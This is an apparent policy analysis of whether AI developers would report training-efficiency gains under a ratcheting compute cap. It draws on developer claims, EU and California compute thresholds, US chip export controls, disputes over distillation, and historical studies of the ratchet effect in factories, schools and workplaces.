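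Moonshot credits the 2.5-fold gain to these changes together with better training and data recipes. An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests that the data could account for a large part of it. Patel and Han combined model designs and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, these give a gain of about 44-fold over six years. That is a little less than the advantage Magic reports over a rival from the same year, though Patel and Han worked at a far smaller scale.

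If the same holds for large models, even a developer that publishes its architecture in full may be keeping the more valuable part to itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a set of six fully open models, notes that developers of open-weight models rarely release their data or the decisions behind it. (Open-weight means that anyone can download the finished model.)

Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* repeated Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure before the technical report was released. The decision rule assumes that a regulator hears whatever the public hears. Here a government did hear the figure, but had no way yet to check it.

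### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

Much of what developers call efficiency has little to do with a training cap. Inference, or running a finished model, takes computation every time someone uses the model, but a cap on training compute doesn't cover it. OpenAI's engineers have reportedly found a way to halve the cost of inference (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*). That would be worth a great deal to a company with so many users, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of operations needed to train the next model.

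| Developer | Announced saving | What became cheaper | Would a training cap count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | About 50-fold | Pre-training | Yes |
| Moonshot | 2.5-fold | Training | Yes |
| Nous Research | 2- to 3-fold | Time needed for pre-training | No, if operations stay the same |
| Subquadratic | Large savings on long texts | Mainly running | Only where training uses long texts |
| OpenAI | 2-fold | Running | No |

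Training can also become faster or cheaper without using fewer operations, which are what a cap counts. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method in which the model reads groups of neighbouring tokens together during the first 20 to 40% of training, and reports training two to three times faster "at matched FLOPs". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists other savings that don't reduce the operation count, such as spreading the work better across chips. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a training run at half the usual price and have no efficiency gain to report to the regulator. Magic's run, by contrast, was cheap because it used fewer operations. Its figures imply a cost of about $2.5 million per 10^24 FLOP, more than twice MIRI's rough estimate, so the saving did not come from cheaper operations.

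Developers compete hardest on running costs, because that is what customers pay for. Franzen (2026), in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, reports that DeepSeek charges as little as $0.003 per million tokens for text the model has recently processed, which matters to customers whose coding agents repeatedly reread the same files. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is mostly about compressing the model's memory of earlier text. *Le nouveau modèle DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 surpasse sa propre version « Pro »* reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% in the summer, and that DeepSeek still undercut it by about 60%. In October, TMTPost's *Edge AI Daily 早报（10月28日）* reported another OpenAI price cut, of 50%, with the release of GPT-6.1 Terra.

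Some methods reduce the compute needed both to train a model and to run it. For example, sending each token through fewer parameters reduces the number of operations at every step. The programmer Simon Willison quotes DeepSeek's figure that V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as an earlier model when it works with a million tokens of text. Falling prices might therefore reflect hidden training gains, but a regulator couldn't rely on them as evidence, since prices also depend on chips, profit margins and how badly the company wants customers. Falling prices could even mislead the regulator, because developers often use extra compute to train a small model for longer than would be efficient, so that it is cheap to run and they can charge less for it.

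Training a model is separate from running it, which makes training gains easier to conceal. A developer could advertise low prices and fast answers, win the customers who care about them, and not mention its training. By hiding a training gain, it would then lose publicity mostly with investors and recruits, so A may be smaller than today's enthusiasm for efficiency suggests. For a startup such as Magic, which needs outside money to train anything larger, even that reduced A could be enough reason to advertise.

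Outsiders can test a developer's claim about running costs, but their tests can be incomplete. In June 2026 the data company Appen published tests of Subquadratic's model, SubQ, that confirmed part of the saving on texts of up to two million tokens. Subquadratic had advertised the model for twelve million tokens, and Clubic found no published measurement at that length. Appen needed only a working model for its tests. To test a claim about training, an outsider would have to repeat the training run or see the developer's records.

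### What developers keep back

How much an outsider can learn about training compute depends mostly on whether the developer releases the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, and if the developer also states the number of training tokens, they can estimate the compute from those two numbers. Some developers also disclose their hardware and training time, which allows a second check. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large model for English and Korean, reports about 70 days of pre-training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, pre-training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

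Outsiders mostly have to guess how efficiently the leading closed models were trained. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times higher, but it calls that figure a "speculative guesstimate" that rests on an assumption about which earlier model OpenAI built o1 from. Magic left Claude, Gemini and the GPT models out of its main comparison because their base models are not available to test. Even one of the best-known accounts of efficient training at a leading developer came from outsiders. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 analysis that concluded that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and larger model, because the company had put more effort into the later stages of training.

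Leading developers also guard their methods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls efficiency gains "compute multipliers" and has described them as secrets that the company shares only with staff who need them. Google DeepMind limits what its researchers may publish. Today these practices keep methods from rivals. Under a ratcheting cap, they would also make it easier to hide gains from a regulator, because fewer people could report them. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who know about a gain from 30 to eight would lower the yearly chance of a report from 45% to 15%.

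Once a product is public, the methods behind it seem to stay secret for months rather than years. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, and several other developers had their own within months, sometimes using several times less compute, according to Epoch AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In both cases, rivals learned from the product that something was possible and could work out how to do it. A gain in training efficiency is harder to copy this way because customers can't see how much compute a model's training took. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research.

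### Do challengers boast while leaders stay silent?

Companies with little compute may advertise efficiency because they have no other way to look competitive, while companies with a lot of compute have no need to. This would explain most of these cases. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Magic says that without 100,000 chips, "there's only one way: algorithmic efficiency." The A.X K2 developers similarly emphasise that they worked with fixed resources and limited time.

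Microsoft is an exception. It has about as much compute as any company, yet its technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, 2026) gives the number of training tokens (30 trillion) and describes the sources of its data and much of its approach to training. Meta is also rich in compute, and it published enough about its Muse Spark model for Magic to credit it with a 3.3-fold gain over Kimi K2. Like Moonshot's and Magic's models, Microsoft's and Meta's have trailed those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer's distance from the frontier may therefore predict its openness about training better than its stock of chips does. A company that is behind wants to show that it is catching up, and it has fewer secrets that the leaders would want.

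Business strategy probably matters too. A developer that releases its weights has already revealed the size of its model, so it gives up little by publishing the rest of its training compute calculation. But companies change their minds about releasing weights. Epoch AI describes Baidu opening its models after R1's success while Alibaba and Meta moved towards closed ones. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out any challenger that finds a large gain and says nothing about it.

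If Epoch AI is right, the leading developers, which now disclose the least, may hold many of the efficiency gains that a compute regulator would most need to know about. Epoch expects companies with more compute to find new methods at least as fast as rivals with less, because they can run more experiments and pay for better researchers. It notes that scaling laws, reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models all came from OpenAI and Google.

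The companies that stay silent about efficiency now might not be the ones that stay silent under a cap. Every developer's largest training run would be held to the same size, so the leaders could no longer impress investors with the scale of their runs and would have a new reason to advertise efficiency. At the same time, disclosing efficiency gains would begin to reduce the compute they were permitted to use. The challengers, which now advertise freely, would face the same reduction.

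### What a headline cost leaves out

The lowest advertised training costs usually cover only the final training run. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of under $6 million for the base model behind R1 excludes earlier research and experiments, as Taboga notes, and Epoch AI calls many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Magic's $0.5 million is also the cost of a single run. The company found its recipe only after a long period in which its larger training runs kept failing, and anyone trying to repeat the result would have to pay for much of that work too.

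Such figures could badly mislead an investor who wants to know what it costs to compete with DeepSeek or Magic, but they would mislead a regulator less. The caps proposed so far apply to individual training runs, so a regulator needs to know how many operations the final run used, and the cost of failed experiments hardly matters to it. It therefore can't dismiss a claim as irrelevant just because journalists have shown that the headline cost is misleading.

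Leaving out the use of other models is more serious for a cap. Epoch AI found that when DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's output, it saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics benchmark. Neither figure includes the compute that went into R1. Moonshot took a similar step with K3, training nine specialised teacher models and then combining their abilities in one. Under Aguirre's counting rule, the teachers' compute would count towards the total, and a developer that left it out would be misreporting.

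A developer can also make its efficiency gain look larger by choosing a less efficient model for comparison. Magic's figure of about 50-fold comes from its comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Against Kimi K2 on the same private code, the advantage was 31-fold. Magic credits Kimi K3 with a 2.5-fold gain over K2 and Muse Spark with a 3.3-fold gain, so its advantage over those newer models would be about 12-fold and 9-fold, if the gains are comparable. The "more than tenfold" in its title is closer to these last two figures than the 50-fold figure in the text is. All of these figures could be accurate, but a regulator would still have to decide which one to use to measure the industry's progress.

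At present, a developer that exaggerates an efficiency gain risks little beyond its reputation. Under a ratcheting cap with full pass-through, it would also lose compute. Suppose a developer with a true tenfold gain announces a fiftyfold one and the regulator believes it. The cap falls by a factor of 50, and the developer's largest legal training run provides only a fifth of the effective compute it had before the discovery. Developers would have good reason to claim less, and the regulator would then have to consider whether a modest claim was honest or understated out of caution.

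## Have existing compute thresholds and chip controls changed what developers reveal?

The European Union and California already impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a set number of operations, and the United States restricts which chips Chinese developers can buy. No developer is publicly known to have hidden an efficiency gain because of these rules. This is only weak evidence that developers would report gains under a ratcheting cap, because none of these rules reliably takes compute away from a developer that reports one.

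| Rule | What it restricts | What a disclosed efficiency gain may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ratcheting cap | The size of a training run | Lower the largest legal run |
| EU AI Act | Nothing, but adds duties above 10^25 FLOP | Bring the developer's next model below the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, but adds duties above 10^26 FLOP | Bring the developer's next model below the threshold |
| US chip controls | Sales of advanced chips to China | Persuade Washington to tighten the controls, or to loosen them |

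### What developers must tell the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The developer can learn this before training begins, because companies allocate computing resources in advance. The notification should give the estimated training compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. The developer may use any estimation method it believes is accurate to within 30%.

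A developer could meet all these requirements and still conceal a threefold efficiency gain, because it must tell the Commission how many operations went into a model but not how much capability it got from them. However, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the Act also requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model's compute, training time, design and energy use. The developer must give relevant parts of this record to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models, on request. The AI Office could then compare the record with the model's test results to estimate how efficient the training was. Since a high estimate would not reduce what the developer may train, the developer has little reason to distort the record.

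The European counting rules also leave out some computation. Developers should count fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the generation of private synthetic data, including data they later discard. They need not count experiments from which their researchers learned to train models more efficiently, or the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one. The rules therefore let a developer accurately report a low figure for a distilled model, which Aguirre's proposed cap would not.

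It is hard to tell whether the EU AI Act has made developers more candid, because they send their compute figures to the European Commission, not the public. Among the companies with reasoning models that Erben and colleagues examined in 2025, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and compute use. The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators still rely on the compute figures developers report and have no independent technical means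 of checking them.

### Have the thresholds moved?

*Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" in light of developments such as algorithmic improvements, so that they continue to reflect the state of the art. It does not specify whether to raise or lower them. A regulator would lower the thresholds as training became more efficient if it wanted to keep covering models of a given capability, or raise them as the largest training runs grew if it wanted to cover only the most advanced models.

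In its guidelines, the Commission leans towards the second aim. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and expects the required level to change over time. Under this approach, an unchanged model can leave the top group because newer models have overtaken it.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, described in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also uses training compute to judge whether a model counts as general-purpose, and it raised that figure before it came into use. Its consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the final guidelines set it at 10^23. The Commission explained that several of its smaller examples were research models from universities and nonprofits,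 which it did not think the law should cover, so the increase had nothing to do with efficiency.

Erben and colleagues, outside experts writing for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the main threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They accepted that more efficient training is a reason to lower it, but gave more weight to the regulator's limited staff, since some projections had hundreds of models passing 10^25 FLOP by 2026. They preferred to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would lower the threshold only as a last resort, partly because a lower threshold would cover many older models.

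They also warned that developers would choose what to disclose to influence the threshold. One option they considered was to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. A leading developer could then raise the threshold by publicising an enormous run, which might free its own smaller models from extra duties. That rule would give the developer a reason to reveal compute, but no particular reason to reveal efficiency.

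In California, SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places further duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. Under the review clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department is to consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to make any changes to the law. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

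California had earlier considered a threshold in effective compute, which would have tightened as training became more efficient. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If training efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations by 2026 without any amendment. A developer that reported a large efficiency gain might have brought its own smaller models under the law. Lawmakers replaced this test with a count of operations and a minimum training cost of $100 million, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

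### Training below the line

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, argue that developers can do this without giving up much capability, by building on existing models or letting a finished model compute for longer when it answers a question. Either way, the model can become more capable without a matching rise in the operations that the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting some of this uncounted computation. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that thresholds encourage developers to keep models under the threshold without making them any less dangerous. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes it compared imposed duties based on computation at inference.

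Under a fixed compute threshold, an efficiency gain helps a developer stay below the limit, and reporting the gain does no harm. With a threefold gain, a developer could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that previously needed 2.7 × 10^25, and truthfully report that the model is below the EU threshold. Its main worry would be that the Commission can also subject a smaller model to the same duties as one above the threshold, because of the model's capabilities or impact. A press release saying that a cheap model matches the market leaders would be useful evidence for such a decision.

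There is little evidence that developers have designed models to avoid the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that about 20 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and many developers had therefore exceeded it despite the prospect of European duties. The methods they describe also make commercial sense without regulation. Epoch AI notes that companies distil models because smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI would also have wanted the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 without regulation. Epoch AI estimates that the score on difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77% between the two models with less than 10% more training compute, although o1's longer computation for each answer contributed too.

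DeepSeek V4 Pro looks more suspicious, but its gap below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too small to be evidence of avoidance. The usual approximation puts its pre-training at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. Erben and colleagues show that for Meta's Llama 3.1, a more detailed count came out about 6% above the same approximation. A similar correction would put V4 Pro just over the threshold, even before adding its later training, though the correction may not carry over to DeepSeek's different design. DeepSeek also had another reason to limit its compute use, since it could not freely buy the best American chips.

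Those chips are a much clearer example of designing around a threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections but almost the same computing speed for AI. A year later the government changed its criteria to cover the H800, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet the new criteria. Nvidia could hardly conceal these changes, because customers need to know a chip's specifications, but a developer can sell access to a model without revealing how efficiently it trained the model.

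### The argument over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that training V3 on H800 chips took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. The cost figure became famous only after R1 came out the following month, and people in the United States drew opposite conclusions from it about export controls.

Dario Amodei argued for tighter controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was roughly in line with this trend. By his account, V3 performed close to American models seven to ten months older and cost less, but the difference in cost was far smaller than newspapers suggested. Amodei expected developers to spend any savings on better models, so they would want more chips.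 He thought that systems smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips, and that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He wanted the government to ban the H20 too. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on China, also asked the White House to consider restricting it.

Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, concluded that the controls had failed. Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own technology. On this view, Chinese engineers had learned from the shortage to manage with fewer chips, while American companies lost sales. Both men had a commercial interest, because Nvidia wanted to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

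The disagreement is largely about whether efficiency replaces chips or makes them more valuable. If a developer wants to train one particular model, a tenfold efficiency gain lets it use a tenth of the chips, so chip controls matter less. But the same gain makes each chip ten times as useful to a developer that wants the best model it can train, and losing one sets that developer back more. Developers have mostly pursued the best model. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less on compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

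After R1's release, the US government first tightened its controls on chip sales to China, then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences, and in August President Trump confirmed a deal that gave the government 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. A year after R1, the policy on chip sales was looser than before the release. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying also influenced these decisions, so it is hard to say how much DeepSeek's figure contributed.

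A Chinese developer in early 2025 could hardly have predicted whether an impressive efficiency claim would lead to tighter or looser controls. In the earlier decision rule, its expected pass-through would have been close to zero, so hiding a gain would have protected very little. Under a ratcheting cap, it would know that a disclosure could only lower the limit. The effect would also come sooner, because a lower cap would apply to the developer's next training run, while export controls mainly affect future chip purchases.

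### Why did Chinese developers keep publicising efficiency?

DeepSeek kept publicizing its low training costs after the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. In September 2025, it reported in *Nature* that training R1 from V3 had cost $294,000. Moonshot also advertised an efficiency gain with Kimi K3 in 2026.

DeepSeek may have published its efficiency gains for the same reasons any other company would. Its low training cost helped make it known around the world, and a reputation for good research attracts staff. In his interview with 36Kr, Liang described open-source releases as more of a cultural choice than a commercial one. He said that engineers found it rewarding when others followed their work, and that openness made a company attractive to them. He also explained how much the chip embargo hurt, so DeepSeek published despite his knowing the harm that tighter controls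 could do.

National prestige may also have encouraged the companies to publish their efficiency figures. Liang attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, on the day DeepSeek released R1, and the Beijing city government later repeated Moonshot's efficiency figure for K3. Official approval is valuable to a Chinese company, but this evidence shows only that officials welcomed the success, not that the companies published their figures to win approval.

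Some Chinese developers may also have wanted to convince Washington that the controls were pointless. There is no direct evidence for this motive, and Liang's complaint about the embargo does not fit it well, because American supporters of the controls could quote it as proof that the controls were working. Still, the H200 decision suggests that such a strategy might have had some chance of success.

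Efficiency claims may have disguised how much hardware the companies had. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3's main training run. Both figures could be right, since a company also needs chips for research and for serving customers.

Outsiders can check the reported cost of the final run for consistency. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each H800 would have had to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60% as the normal range, so the claim is plausible. But the token count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek, so this check could reveal an exaggeration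 only if the two figures were inconsistent.

Export controls may encourage developers to exaggerate their efficiency rather than conceal it. A developer with smuggled chips has to explain how it trained such a good model, and it could claim exceptional efficiency. Under a ratcheting cap, a developer that had secretly exceeded the limit could give the same explanation, but the regulator might respond by lowering the cap.

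### The distillation dispute

American officials instead attribute some of the efficiency to distillation, which can look like an efficiency gain. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

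DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of this accusation when it published its *Nature* paper. It said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in its training data contained text that OpenAI's models had written. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

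The second view fits the public evidence better. Distillation can't account for everything, since Moonshot and DeepSeek have published designs that use fewer operations per token, which outsiders can examine in the released models. But nobody outside the companies can measure how much of their training data came from American models, so the size of distillation's contribution is unknown.

Distillation also gives a developer a reason to publicise its efficiency while saying little about its data. Customers and investors will admire a low training cost more if they think the company achieved it alone. A regulator that believed this too could set a ratcheting cap far too low. Suppose a developer announces a sixfold gain, of which twofold comes from a better design and threefold from distilling another company's model. If the regulator cuts the cap by a factor of six, developers who adopt the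 better design but lack access to a stronger model could train with only a third of the effective compute the regulator meant to allow.

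## What happened elsewhere when better performance brought stricter targets?

Other kinds of work offer more direct evidence than existing AI rules on how people respond to a ratchet. Factory managers, machine operators, teachers and salespeople have all held back when good results would raise their next target. In some workplaces, though, researchers found almost none of this behaviour, usually because people didn't notice the ratchet or their employers took back only part of an improvement.

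### Hidden reserves in Soviet factories

Soviet planners usually set a factory's target by adding to its output from the previous year. A manager earned a bonus for meeting the target and risked dismissal for repeatedly missing it. *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the American economist Joseph Berliner, described how managers coped. Berliner drew on Soviet publications and on interviews with former Soviet citizens living as displaced persons in Germany, among whom he spent seven months.

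Managers understated what their plants could produce, asked for more materials than they needed and kept the difference as a "safety factor". When they beat a plan, they took care not to beat it by much. They did this partly as insurance, because supplies often arrived late and the plan didn't allow for delays. Planners knew what managers were doing and tended to set targets above the figures managers proposed, so a manager who gave an honest figure could end up with an impossible plan.

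In 1954 the Soviet Union's Kornevskii Silicate Brick Plant cut the baking time of its bricks to 9.8 hours, when the industry average was 12.4, according to an account quoted by Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system. Its plan for 1955 allowed 9.7 hours. The plant then had trouble getting raw materials, missed its plan for the first quarter and was listed as a lagging enterprise, although it was producing more per unit of equipment than other plants that had met their plans. If the planners would otherwise have held the plant to the industry average, they tightened its target by slightly more than the whole gain, a pass-through of about 1.04. Cliff also quotes the head of planning at another firm, who asked why he should "go in for charity" by telling his superiors what the plant could do.

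Berliner treated these practices as a normal part of running a Soviet factory. He drew on interviews with people who had left the country, most of whom knew its factories from before or during the war. Those interviews can't show what share of managers hid capacity or how much they hid. His evidence is much better on why managers did it than on how much output the country lost.

### Piece rates that fell when workers earned too much

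Workers in capitalist factories behaved in much the same way when they were paid a set price per piece. The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop in the 1940s and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). His fellow operators reported no more than about $1.25 an hour in piecework earnings, even on jobs where they could have made more. One explained that if he turned in $1.50 an hour, the company would retime the job the next day and halve the price, leaving him with 85 cents an hour. By his reckoning, he would gain 25 cents an hour for one shift and lose 40 cents an hour on every later one.

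Roy also saw loafing that had little to do with future prices. On jobs that paid so badly that operators could barely beat their guaranteed hourly wage, they worked slowly and took the wage. Counting all the idle time in the shop as a ratchet effect would therefore exaggerate the effect. The same caution applies to AI, since a developer may neglect efficiency research simply because other work pays better.

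Workers often restricted output as a group. *Incentive-Wage Plans and Collective Bargaining* (Joiner and Kennedy, 1942), a bulletin of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists limits on output and refusals to work with "pace-setters" among the ways workers resisted incentive pay. In an older case study from a woodworking plant, a man fitting brass plates found he could easily beat the usual number. His colleagues warned him that if the boss noticed, everyone would have to match him and the rates would fall.

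An outsider in a real workplace can rarely tell how much a worker could have produced. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) reports an experiment that avoided this problem. In it, 229 people recruited through a Texas university stuffed fundraising letters into envelopes during two ten-minute periods. A comparison group of 42 earned 20 cents per envelope in both periods and averaged 34.6 envelopes in the first, which gave a measure of how much people could produce. Another 45 learned beforehand that anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second.

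The threatened workers averaged 29.4 envelopes, 15% fewer than the comparison group. Of these workers, 71% stayed at or below 29, compared with 24% of the comparison group, so roughly three fifths of those who could have passed the threshold chose not to. They had good reason to hold back, because an average worker who stopped at 29 gave up about $1.12 in the first period and protected about $4.47 in the second.

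Holding back also made the threatened workers worse at the job. Another group worked at full speed in the first period and then had their pay cut to 10 cents regardless. In the second period, the threatened workers completed 3.8 (about 9%) fewer envelopes than this group, even though most of them were still earning 20 cents. Cardella and Depew attribute the gap to lost practice.

The effect almost disappeared when Cardella and Depew judged people in groups of seven and cut everyone's pay only if at least four of them passed 29. Average output was 33.5, not significantly below the comparison group, because each worker could rely on others to hold back. When groups could first talk privately for three minutes, the average fell to 31.7 and 53% stayed at or below 29.

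A worldwide compute cap would also be collective, but this result is less reassuring there because one fast worker in the experiment seldom changed the group's pay. Under the rule that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest, a single model that sets a new efficiency record could lower the cap for everybody, so a developer would know that its own disclosure mattered.

### How long people expect to live with the new target

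Someone who won't have to meet the next target has no reason to keep it low. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this idea to look for a ratchet effect in North Carolina's schools. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid all teachers at a school a bonus if pupils' test scores beat a target based on their earlier scores. Good results in fifth grade therefore raised the target for sixth grade. A school that taught pupils up to eighth grade would have to meet that higher target, but if a school ended at fifth grade, the pupils' next school would have to meet it instead.

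Macartney had data for 1994 to 2005 on about 850 schools that ended at fifth grade and about 100 that continued to eighth. The two groups also differed in other ways, since most of the schools that continued were rural. Macartney therefore calculated the change in fifth-grade scores after the bonuses began, compared it between the two groups, and subtracted the same comparison for fourth grade to cancel out any trend that affected both grades equally.

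Fifth-grade scores rose more in schools that ended at fifth grade, by 4.7 to 5.9% of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores are spread. This difference was substantial, since earlier research estimated that teachers affect scores by 8 to 15% of a standard deviation. A similar comparison with schools that ended at sixth grade found a difference in the same direction, but it was no longer statistically significant when Macartney excluded schools that had changed which grades they taught.

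Teachers' effort accounted for more than half of the effect. Principals also appear to have moved their better teachers between grades. An AI developer could similarly move its best researchers from work on training efficiency to work on making inference cheaper.

The evidence from schools also suggests that a developer's expectations about the cap matter. Leaders who think the treaty will collapse within a year, or who plan to leave the industry soon, have little reason to keep next year's limit from being tightened.

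Managers can also choose when to hold back. In *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, Bouwens and Kroos (2011) studied retail store managers whose sales targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who had done well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the last one, presumably because they could without endangering that year's results. Those who held back were more likely than the others to beat the next year's target.

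A regulator that reviewed a cap once a year could have the same problem. A developer that discovered a better method in November might wait until after the December review to report it and so keep the old cap for another year. An investigator would struggle to tell this delay from ordinary caution, since developers need time to confirm that a method works at scale.

The largest modern estimate comes from the sales staff of a Chilean drinks company. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) found that salespeople sold 19% more on average when the company reduced ratcheting by one standard deviation. The response was not proportional to the amount of ratcheting. Bojilov and colleagues suggest that this may explain why field studies disagree, because the workplaces studied ratchet to different degrees.

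Targets worked best when they took into account how other people in similar jobs had performed, according to a five-year study of a travel company with hundreds of branches, described by IESE (2015), a Spanish business school. A manager then has less influence over the next target. Similarly, a cap based on the industry's average efficiency would change less in response to one developer's disclosure than a cap based on the best result.

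### Why some workers did not hold back

The clearest null result comes from a warehouse experiment reported in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023). The researchers persuaded the company running the warehouse to randomly assign new employees to different pay schemes. Under one scheme, a worker's bonus depended on speed relative to a target rate, and the company used the worker's current speed to set later targets, so working fast would make future bonuses harder to earn.

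Among 1,294 new employees, those whose targets rose when they performed better worked only 0.1% more slowly, a difference that could easily be chance. Abeler and colleagues calculated that fully rational workers would have slowed by at least 5.5%. A second experiment gave 1,447 workers ten months, and so more time to learn how the scheme worked, but they slowed by only 1%. The workers did respond to money, as they had worked 12.5% harder when the company moved from hourly wages to bonuses with fixed targets.

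Most of the workers hadn't noticed the ratchet. Abeler and colleagues later gave warehouse workers an online task with either the same complicated pay rule or a simpler one. When asked for the best strategy, 19% of those with the complicated rule mentioned its effect on later pay, compared with 44% of those with the simple rule. Workers with the simple rule also held back almost as much as the rational model predicted. Those who spotted the incentive to hold back during the online task had also tended to hold back more in the warehouse.

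An AI company would probably notice that reporting an efficiency gain could lead to a tighter cap. The link is easy to work out, and the company employs lawyers and analysts to study the rules that affect it. The warehouse result is therefore a poor guide to what AI developers would do.

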